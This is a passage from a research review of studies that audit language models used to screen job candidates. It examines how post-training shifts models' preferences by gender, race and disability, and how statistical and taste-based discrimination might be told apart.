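Both models respond equally strongly to the job, but only the first is biased against women in male-dominated jobs. The second resembles the many models that prefer women in almost every job. Text can therefore explain why a model favors women more in jobs with a higher share of women, even when its bias doesn't switch from favoring men to favoring women. This is because models tend to rank jobs similarly by their share of women but differ in their estimates of the overall share.

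The pattern can appear only if λ is above zero and the CV leaves some doubt. It should be clearest in jobs that are strongly associated with one gender in text, such as carpentry or nursing. If only the best women apply for a male-dominated job, an employer with accurate beliefs would favour them, but a model that relies on word associations would favour men.

The ethnic associations a model learns from text may depend more on the occupation than on its working conditions. Van der Linden and colleagues found that Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, while Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 percentage points. If such associations affected ratings, Asian applicants would gain in some well-paid scientific jobs and Hispanic applicants in some badly paid ones, so minorities would not face a general penalty in favourable jobs. A model could more plausibly learn to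 link foreign names with weak language skills, because people often write about immigrants and language together. It could apply that link to a job that demands good Dutch even when the CV says the applicant speaks it well, whereas an employer who believed the CV would not.

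## What happens to the pattern when models are trained to follow instructions?

Post-training seems to have more effect on which group a language model favours than on the jobs in which it favours that group. After post-training, most models favour women and Black candidates. In the largest study, women have an advantage even in the most male-dominated occupations, where the pattern reported for ChatGPT would imply a penalty.

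### The same models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues generated 100 fictitious candidates for each of 177 occupations, using official American data on the education, experience and skills each job requires. Each CV came in eight versions, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not, with these details stated explicitly in a block near the top. The researchers then drew 400 pairs of differently qualified candidates per occupation, and each of 29 models picked one candidate from every pair, making 70,800 choices per model. Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned and nine were pre-trained, which gave ten matched pairs of the same model before and after post-training.

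Since the two candidates in a pair differ in their qualifications, a regression has to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the CV:

log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications).

The ratio on the left is the odds of choosing A. For women in the instruction-tuned models, β is 0.119, which multiplies the odds by e^0.119, or about 1.13. So if a man and a woman have the same qualifications, the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100. The odds are 8% higher for Black candidates than for equally qualified White ones, and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for non-disabled ones.

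| Chance of being chosen over an equally qualified candidate | Pre-trained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 48.3% |

These preferences matter mainly when candidates are closely matched. If a man's qualifications gave him a 90% chance of being chosen over a rival, a woman with the same qualifications would have a 91% chance.

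According to Wang and colleagues, post-training amplifies the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsens the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages need some care. Pre-trained models choose almost at random, and randomness dilutes every influence on a choice, including the influence of a good CV. In the ten matched pairs, post-training also multiplied the weight of each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. One can allow for this by dividing each group effect by the effect of a year's work experience:

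| Group effect in months of work experience | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −4.4 | −2.6 |

By this measure, women and Black candidates gained only slightly from post-training, and the disability penalty shrank. The larger figures are still the relevant ones for applicants, who care about their chance of being chosen. But they are weak evidence that post-training taught the models something new about women or Black people, because much of the change could come from teaching the models to answer the question properly.

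### Women in men's jobs

To test whether the female advantage depends on the occupation, Wang and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of women, from 0 (most male) to 1 (most female). They then estimated how the effect of being a woman changes with this rank, controlling for the occupation's average wage and size.

| | Woman's chance in the most male occupation | Woman's chance in the most female occupation | Slope in log odds (standard error) |
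|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-trained models | 50.0% | 51.3% | 0.053 (0.017) |
| Instruction-tuned models | 52.5% | 53.5% | 0.038 (0.024) |

In the pre-trained models, women do better in jobs where women are more common, which is what we would expect if the models had learned associations between jobs and genders from text. The slope is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the line starts at zero, so even these models don't penalise women in male-dominated jobs. The slope also probably doesn't reflect an estimate of who would do the job well, because the models' choices depend little on qualifications. The text of a nursing vacancy may just make a CV marked "female" a slightly more likely answer.

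In the instruction-tuned models the slope is not significant, but its 95% interval, about −0.01 to 0.085, includes the pre-trained models' slope as well as zero. In the matched pairs, post-training lowered the slope by 0.017, which is less than the standard error of 0.025. These results therefore don't show that post-training removed the slope. Post-training did raise the whole line, so that women have an advantage at both ends. Unlike Galos and Coppock's line for human recruiters, the instruction-tuned models' line never crosses from favouring men to favouring women.

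However, the slope did not grow in proportion to the other weights. Post-training roughly quadrupled the weights on qualifications. If it had also quadrupled the slope, the slope would now be about 0.2, far above the top of the interval. So an occupation's share of women probably counts for less than it did before, relative to what is on the CV.

Women's advantage is larger in better-paid occupations. In an occupation with a middling share of women, a woman's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified man rises from 52.4% when the wage is one standard deviation below average to 53.6% when it is one standard deviation above. The pre-trained models show almost no such increase, and the matched pairs indicate that post-training introduced it. Black candidates' advantage also seems to rise with wages, from 51.6% to 52.3% over the same range, but this result is not quite significant at the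 5% level (p = 0.051).

This is the opposite of what we would expect if ethnic bias mainly penalised candidates for favourable jobs. It doesn't directly contradict Lippens's result, because his favourable jobs were full-time and daytime ones, and he didn't use wages. The wage gradient also compares different occupations, so it can't show what happens when the same job is better paid. And recruiters have little reason to worry about language when a Black American applies for an American job, whereas that worry was a large part of the explanation for the Belgian pattern. Still, across 177 occupations, the models did not on average mark down Black candidates for the better jobs.

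### Returns to skills, and CVs without experience

Wang and colleagues argue that the mechanisms resemble statistical discrimination by human employers, even though the outcomes differ. They tested two of them.

The first test asked whether the same qualification is worth more to some groups. For a White, non-disabled man, an extra standard deviation of general skills adds 0.19 to the log odds of being chosen. For an otherwise identical woman it adds 0.32, and the increases for Black and disabled candidates are similar. Combined with the average effects above, this gives roughly the following chances when both candidates in a pair have the same CV:

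| Skills on both CVs | Woman against man | Black against White | Disabled against non-disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One standard deviation below average | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| Average | 53% | 52% | 48% |
| One standard deviation above average | 56% | 55% | 52% |

Under Phelps's formula, a steeper response to the CV means that the employer considers the group's CVs more reliable. Aigner and Cain thought it more realistic that employers consider minority applicants' CVs less reliable, and most explanations of why minorities lose out in good jobs depend on that assumption. The result also differs from what Hoffmann and colleagues found in France, where freelancers with Arabic names did relatively well when they were inexperienced.

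Better-paid occupations presumably require more skill, so the returns to skills and the wage gradient may be partly the same finding. They can't be entirely the same, because disabled candidates get the extra return to skills but don't do better as an occupation's wage rises.

For the second test, Wang and colleagues looked at candidates with no work experience. Their CVs had no work section, so they also lacked the skills, which were included in the descriptions of past jobs. If models rely on negative assumptions about a group when they have little information about a candidate, the group should do worse in this test.

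| Effect on the odds of being chosen, instruction-tuned models | With work experience | Without work experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman | +15% | +10% |
| Black | +10% | +8% |
| Disabled | −7% | −11% |

The change is significant for women and disabled candidates. For Black candidates it is about the size of its standard error, although the matched pairs show a significant shift against them after post-training. Wang and colleagues call these changes "additional penalties". That term may be misleading when applied to women and Black candidates, who remain ahead of equally inexperienced men and White candidates.

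Only the result for disability looks like textbook statistical discrimination, in which a low prior for the group matters more when the CV contains less information. A low prior for women could explain why their advantage shrinks, but not why they have one. Candidates without a work section also really have no experience, so leaving it out makes the CV weaker as well as less informative. If CV quality affects models' judgments of women and disabled people more, as the first test suggests, these groups should do relatively worse with a weak CV even if it is no less informative. The two tests may therefore have detected the same mechanism.

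### What the training data contain

To find out why post-training helps women and Black candidates more than disabled ones, Wang and colleagues looked at the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose developer publishes all of its training data. They examined 110,295 conversations meant to teach safe behaviour, of which 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The differences were larger among conversations that argue for a group's equality, with 34% fewer about disability than about gender and 40% fewer than about race.

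A model could plausibly learn to favour the groups defended in such conversations. But a comparison of three groups is weak evidence, and their ranking by amount of this content only partly matches their ranking by advantage. There is about 10% more of this content about race than about gender, yet women have a larger advantage than Black candidates.

A second comparison of models before and after post-training also gives reason for doubt. Bone and colleagues tested ten models on 76 graduate occupations, using names to signal race and gender and graduation dates to signal age. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black applicants relative to White applicants by 1.5 percentage points, and the rate for women relative to men by 1.1 points. In Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, the corresponding shift for women is about 2.5 points when the decision is close.

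Even these small shifts came largely from a few models. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had penalised Black names by 7.1 and 6.5 points before post-training and treated the races almost equally afterwards. Without them, the average shift for race is close to zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points, the shift for gender falls to 0.5 points. In Olmo 3, the advantage of Black names fell from 2 points to nothing during the first stage of post-training, and the advantage of women stayed at about 2.5 points throughout. So anything Olmo learned from the conversations about equality didn't show up when names were the only cue.

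The difference between the two studies may be due to how they signal identity. A CV that states a candidate's race, gender and disability in a separate block makes it fairly obvious that these are under scrutiny, and post-training may have its strongest effect in such cases.

The result for age is clearer. Post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 by 3.6 points relative to those under 35, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Anything models learn about fairness in post-training doesn't seem to extend to everyone discrimination law protects.

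### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Audits of successive models suggest that the direction of bias has changed since 2023. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models on about 6,000 entry-level American job postings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from the model family that Lippens used, significantly favoured White names or men.

| Model | Released | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
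| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues report gender results for twelve of the thirteen. Ten of those favoured women and two showed no gap.

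They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White applicants in its pre-training data, that later post-training overcorrected it, and that the newest methods are approaching neutrality. Parts of this account are doubtful. GPT-3.5-turbo had itself gone through post-training, so the comparison is between different kinds of post-training. The pre-trained models in Wang and colleagues' study slightly preferred Black candidates, and those in Bone and colleagues' study showed almost no average gap, so it isn't obvious that pre-training text alone produces a preference for White applicants. The newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1, also doesn't fit the claim about neutrality, since it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

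One old model is also weak evidence for a claim about a generation of models. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men, so even the direction of its gender bias depends on the test. Its resemblance to human employers also depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applications, so a gap of 2.12 points is a discrimination ratio of about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

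Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common mechanism. But the correlation between the race and gender gaps is only about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no clear preference by race, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. If post-training gives models a general inclination to help disadvantaged groups, its strength for one group does little to predict its strength for another.

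None of these gaps can confirm or refute the pattern across jobs, because Gao and colleagues didn't split them by occupation.

### Adding a real employer

A model that treats candidates equally when given a simple prompt may favor some groups when the prompt describes a real company. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen real CVs of IT workers and told them in four different ways not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the prompt included Meta's company culture page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CV. They also favored women over men, though usually by a smaller margin.

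Asking the models to reason in writing first made this gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt said that only the top 10% of applicants should advance. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's page, and tested a Texas job with the culture page of Palantir, a data-analysis company. The preference for Black and female candidates persisted in both cases.

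Part of the effect may come from a higher cutoff. In the simple setting, Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates, so a name could change few decisions. In the realistic setting, it accepted 40%. If its underlying ratings were normally distributed, the higher cutoff alone would widen a gap of 2 points to nearly 4. The actual gap was 11, so the company description must have had some other effect too.

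Karvonen and Marks tested only one field, IT, so their results can't show how bias varies between jobs. But they still help test the pattern that Lippens described. If models followed it, they should have marked down women because IT is mostly male, and Black candidates because most people would consider a selective post at a famous company a favourable job.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* is a little more informative about jobs. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made nine instruction-tuned models choose between equally qualified candidates for jobs such as software engineer and nurse practitioner. The models generally chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups. The exception was a sales job for German speakers, where the gaps were smaller or reversed. A model that associates White American names with speaking German would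 behave like this, so the result fits the idea that beliefs about language affect ratings. But this is only one job, and many other things about it could explain the result.

### Does a norm against bias fit the theory?

Suppose that post-training teaches a model to give members of certain groups a fixed bonus, whatever the job. The gap in job j would then be

gap_j (women minus men) = bonus + (1 − r) × (difference in priors in job j).

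The second term is Phelps's formula, which produces any variation between jobs. The bonus only moves the line up or down. This describes Wang and colleagues' main result quite well. In the most male-dominated occupation, post-training raised the effect of being a woman by 0.11 in log odds, while the slope hardly changed. A model could therefore keep its associations between jobs and genders and still favour women in every job.

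A bonus that has nothing to do with productivity falls outside statistical discrimination and is closer to taste-based discrimination with the sign reversed. Calling it a norm against bias is also generous, because a norm of equal treatment would give a gap of zero, and one of Karvonen and Marks's prompts explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups.

One version of the theory could nevertheless produce something similar. An employer might believe that women had to clear higher hurdles to obtain the same qualifications, so that a woman's CV understates her ability by h points. The employer would correct for this by adding h to the signal before weighing it, and if the priors and the reliability were the same for both genders, women would lead by

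r × h.

This lead should shrink when the CV contains less information, because there is less of a signal to correct. Women's advantage in Wang and colleagues' study is indeed smaller among candidates without experience. The belief that women have faced higher hurdles could even be accurate. But those hurdles are presumably highest in male-dominated occupations, so women's advantage should be largest there, and the estimates suggest it is, if anything, smaller. The explanation also doesn't fit the models' treatment of disabled people, who have faced hurdles too but are penalised.

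The fixed bonus doesn't fit everything either. It should be the same in well-paid and badly paid occupations, but the female advantage grows with wages. It also seems to apply only to some tasks, since the models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. Perhaps models have learned that favouring women is appropriate in hiring decisions, particularly for senior jobs where people complain about the lack of women. They would then be imitating a social convention, which wouldn't require any estimate of how productive women are.

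An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a model the same pairs of CVs and asking, in separate prompts, which candidate to interview and which would perform better after a year in the job. If the model infers that women's ability is higher than their CVs indicate, it should choose women more often on both questions. If it has learned a convention about hiring, it should choose them more often mainly on the first, though it might also apply the convention to its predictions.

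## Does the gap shrink when the model knows more about the applicant?

More information about the applicant shrinks the gap in some tests of language models, widens it in others and often leaves it about the same. Testing this can help distinguish group priors from dislike, which can produce the same pattern across jobs. If every applicant could prove how good their Dutch is, a gap caused by doubts about minority applicants' Dutch should almost disappear, as Phelps's formula implies, but a gap caused by dislike should remain.

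### When more information widens the gap

Better information about applicants narrows the gap in models like Phelps's, where ability and noise are normally distributed, but can widen it in others (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025, *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*).

Suppose an employer believes that 30% of group A and 10% of group B can do a job. Each applicant has either a good CV or a bad one. If CVs are 80% accurate, 80% of applicants who can do the job have a good CV and 80% of the others have a bad one.

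| What the employer sees | Chance that an applicant from A can do the job | Chance that an applicant from B can | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No CV | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Bad CV, 80% accurate | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| Good CV, 80% accurate | 63% | 31% | 32 |
| Good CV, 99% accurate | 98% | 92% | 6 |

This employer doesn't dislike group B, but a fairly informative good CV widens the gap from 20 points to 32. A researcher who sent only good CVs might wrongly conclude that priors weren't the cause. With only bad CVs, the gap would shrink. Escudé and colleagues point out that in correspondence audits generally, the effect of information on the measured gap can depend on which CVs the researcher chose. Nearly complete information does narrow the gap. A good test therefore needs both strong and weak CVs, and at least one signal that leaves little doubt about the applicant.

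### Cutting CVs short

Wang and Wu designed *JobFair* partly to test whether a model's bias changes with the amount of other information about the applicant. They call the bias statistical if it changes and taste-based if it stays the same. They used 300 real CVs, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction. Ten models scored the CVs from 0 to 10, either with an added line giving the applicant's gender as male or female, or without that line. The models also scored shortened versions that kept a random 10%, 40% or 60% of each CV's passages.

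Wang and Wu ranked the three versions of each CV from 1 (best) to 3, and fitted

rank gap = α + β × log(number of words).

The rank gap is the man's rank minus the woman's, so a positive gap means the woman did better. The researchers found a significant β in only two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B, and concluded that the bias in the other eight was taste-based. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) repeats the inference, citing the result as a sign that gender affects evaluations independently of qualifications.

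The results are less clear than that. Because they ran about 100 tests, Wang and Wu counted a slope as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0005. At the usual 5% level, six of the ten slopes are significant, when chance would produce about one every two studies of this size. The table shows what these six slopes imply for a CV cut to a tenth of its words:

| Model | Rank gap, full CV | Rank gap, a tenth of the CV | p-value of the slope |
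|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.0002 |

In the top three models, women's advantage is smaller when the CV is longer, as expected if the advantage comes from a prior. In the bottom three, the advantage is larger when the CV is longer, which fits neither Phelps's formula nor a fixed taste.

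Wang and Wu also treat α as the size of the taste-based bias, but α is the fitted gap for a CV of one word, where the logarithm is zero. An employer who relies on priors would show the largest gap there, where it has the least information. Taste-based bias is instead the gap that remains when the employer knows everything relevant. For example, Wang and Wu read Llama-3-8B's negative α as a taste-based bias against women, although the model ranked women slightly ahead on full CVs.

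A bigger difficulty is that a longer CV need not be more informative. A random 60% of the passages may include the degree and the last job, and the rest may add little. Keita and colleagues, who used the same public collection of 2,484 CVs, report that a placeholder replaces the employer's name in all but one. Even the full CVs therefore lack information that a recruiter would use to judge experience. Cutting a CV also makes the application look worse, so it changes the applicant's apparent quality as well as the reliability of the evidence.

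The prompt adds to the problem because it called for a rating of the "sufficiency of the information" showing that the applicant suited the role, based only on the CV. A model that follows this instruction should give a short CV a low score whoever sent it, without using assumptions about women to fill the gaps.

There is some evidence that shortening the CVs worked as intended. When Wang and Wu replaced gender with whether the applicant lived nearby or had a job last year, the effect of these details on GPT-4o's rankings clearly changed with the length of the CV. This makes a flat slope for gender more informative, at least if length affects other models as it does GPT-4o.

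GPT-3.5's results are the strongest evidence for a bias that doesn't depend on information. Its gap was 0.34 with full CVs, and its slope implies a gap of about 0.2 to 0.4 with a tenth of the text. If cutting the CVs had reduced the signal reliability r from 0.8 to 0.4, a gap caused by priors should have roughly tripled.

### Descriptions and numbers

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, varied the kind of information instead of the amount of text. They asked GPT-4 for advice, such as what salary to offer a new employee, about people with 40 different names, and repeated each prompt 100 times per name. Some prompts gave only the name and the job, some added that the applicant had three years of experience, and some added both the experience and the previous salary.

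| Average offer, men minus women | Name only | Experience added | Previous salary also added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security guard | $256 | $251 | −$198 |
| Software developer | $1,035 | $895 | −$76 |
| Lawyer | $3,638 | $5,235 | −$605 |

Giving the model the applicant's experience hardly changed the gender gap for guards and developers, but widened it by 44% for lawyers. Giving it the previous salary removed men's advantage in all three jobs. The racial gap for lawyers varied even more. Applicants with Black names got $527 more than those with White names when the model was given only the name, $2,110 less when it was also given their experience, and $340 more when it was given their previous salary.

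The salary result is consistent with Phelps's formula with r close to 1, because a previous salary nearly answers the question and a prior would have little effect. But GPT-4 may just have adjusted the number in the prompt. Even a prejudiced recruiter would show no gap if they set pay by adding 5% to the last salary. When the prompt said that a developer had previously earned $105,000, GPT-4's average offer was about $110,000 for every group. In prompts about athletes, which stated where similar players had ranked, it gave the same answer every time.

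A researcher could check this by quoting a salary that gives no information about the applicant, such as the salary of an employee in another department. If the gap still disappeared, the model would be anchoring on the number, and the result would provide little evidence about its beliefs.

The effect of experience on the lawyers' gap doesn't fit the formula if each group has a single prior, but it could fit if the prior depends on what else the model knows. Salinas and colleagues suggest something like this for house prices. Given only the seller's name, GPT-4 recommended offering Black sellers $3,152 more than White ones. After it read a description of the house, it recommended offering Black sellers $26,818 less, and some of its answers explicitly assumed that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The description gave the model something new to stereotype. However,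 if priors can change with every detail, the theory can explain a wider gap as easily as a narrower one, so it no longer predicts much.

Adding numbers to the prompt doesn't always shrink the gap either. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for Chicago's city council the same 43% chance of winning, with or without a description of their background. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates were 45% for Black names and 52% for White names.

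A newer test outside hiring fits the theory better. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared vague descriptions of students with concrete metrics. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with metrics. It fell from 0.31 to 0.08 for socioeconomic groups and from 0.15 to 0.06 for racial groups. Part of the fall could be an artefact, because random variation inflates an average that ignores direction, and metrics may make a model's answers less variable.

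In one question the bias also changed direction. Models blamed immigrant students for lack of effort more than other students when the descriptions were vague but positive, and less when they gave neutral metrics. In Phelps's formula, more precise information can shrink a gap to zero but can't reverse it. However, the descriptions differed in tone as well as precision, so the reversal may have more to do with how good the student's record looked.

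### Interviews as well as CVs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, gave models much more information about each applicant. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each included a CV and a recorded interview in which the applicant described their experience and said how they would handle various classroom situations. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5.

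The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the CVs without the interviews, it again rated women and minorities moderately higher.

If these gaps came from priors, they should have been noticeably larger without the interviews. Their persistence fits better with the fixed bonus that could explain women's advantage across occupations. But the comparison involves one model and one job, and it doesn't show how much the interviews influenced the model's ratings. If GPT-3.5 based its ratings mostly on the CV, removing the interviews would barely have changed r.

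A model might expect minority teachers to do better in the Texas district because many pupils there belong to minorities. The researchers also replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the gaps remained, so this belief about productivity is unlikely to be the main cause.

All three audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since replaced. More recent hiring studies have rarely varied how reliable a signal is. Wang, Shen and Thaler's test of CVs without work experience comes closest, but leaving out the experience made the CVs weaker as well as less informative. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) combines group membership with a credential, but the finding in its title fits several explanations. A fixed penalty for White men and a separate penalty for lacking a degree would put White men without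 degrees last even if the degree had no effect on the gap.

### Misreading the CV

A model might also misjudge an applicant without any prior about the group. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated the writers of texts in African American Vernacular English as less hireable than the writers of texts in standard American English, and the difference was significant for 14 models. A model could do this because it mistakes dialect for bad writing, regardless of what it would predict about Black workers in general.

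Models can also misread information in a group's favor. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates whose awards or memberships revealed their race and gender. The models wrongly judged White men to be the better candidate at a rate of 0.14, while the average for other groups was 0.24. This may be because a model counts an award from a society for women engineers as an extra achievement.

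Suppose a model reads a minority applicant's signal as b points lower than it is. The resulting gap is

r × b,

which grows as the signal gets more weight. A gap caused by priors does the opposite. So a gap that fails to shrink isn't necessarily a sign of taste, and one that grows is a reason to suspect misreading.

An audit that changes only the name also allows a more direct reply to the objection. If a model treats "good Dutch" as a weaker claim under a Turkish name, the name must have caused the difference, because the words are the same. The model is then using an association with the group to interpret the CV, even if it has no separate expectation about the group's productivity. Bohren and colleagues' definition of inaccurate statistical discrimination includes mistaken beliefs about signals. This reply doesn't work for dialect, where the text itself differs.

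### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary the applicant's group, the job's need for a skill and the reliability of the evidence about that skill. A researcher could write two versions of an administrative vacancy in Flanders, with the same title, pay and length. Dutch would have a weight of 0.1 in the work in one version and 0.4 in the other. Each CV would appear under both a Flemish and a Turkish name and give a score out of 100 for written Dutch, described as either "self-rated" or "tested". Changing that one word would change the reliability of the score without changing the score itself or the length of the CV.

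The test should be one that the employer gives to everybody, because a language certificate would look odd on a native speaker's CV and might suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. The CV also shouldn't mention other languages. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs from Singapore that had no names. The models could still infer ethnicity and gender from languages, hobbies and volunteering, and they favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

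The table shows the gap each account predicts between Flemish and Turkish names. The sizes are invented, and r is 0.5 for a self-rated score and 0.9 for a tested one unless the row gives a different value.

| Account | Little Dutch, self-rated | Little Dutch, tested | Much Dutch, self-rated | Much Dutch, tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Priors for Dutch of 80 and 60 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Equal dislike in both jobs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
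| More dislike in the job that needs Dutch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Turkish applicants' scores read as 10 points too low | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Equal priors of 70, but self-ratings more reliable for Flemish names (0.8 against 0.5), with a score of 80 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

With self-rated scores, priors and job-dependent dislike predict exactly the same gaps, so an audit that compared only the two jobs couldn't tell them apart. They differ in how much testing shrinks the gap. If priors are the cause, testing shrinks it by 3.2 points in the job that needs much Dutch and by 0.8 in the other, a difference of 2.4. The difference is zero for either kind of dislike and −1.2 for misreading. A fixed bonus for minority applicants would produce the same pattern as equal dislike, but with the opposite sign. To detect unequal reliability, the researcher would also need low scores, because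 the gaps in the last row change sign at a score of 60.

Varying the scores also shows whether the word "tested" changes how much weight the model gives a score. In the job that needs much Dutch, each extra point on the score should raise the rating by 0.2 points when it is self-rated and 0.36 when it is tested. If the two increases were the same, the model would be giving both scores equal weight, so an unchanged gap would not be evidence of dislike.

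The researcher should also repeat the experiment with arithmetic scores. If these shrank the gap as much as Dutch-language scores did, the model would probably be reacting to any sign of rigour, or using a more general prior about ability. The results would point to a belief about language only if the Dutch-language scores shrank the gap more.

The experiment is feasible. If ratings vary as much as ChatGPT's did in Lippens's study, about 15,000 ratings, less than half the number he collected, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 60,000.
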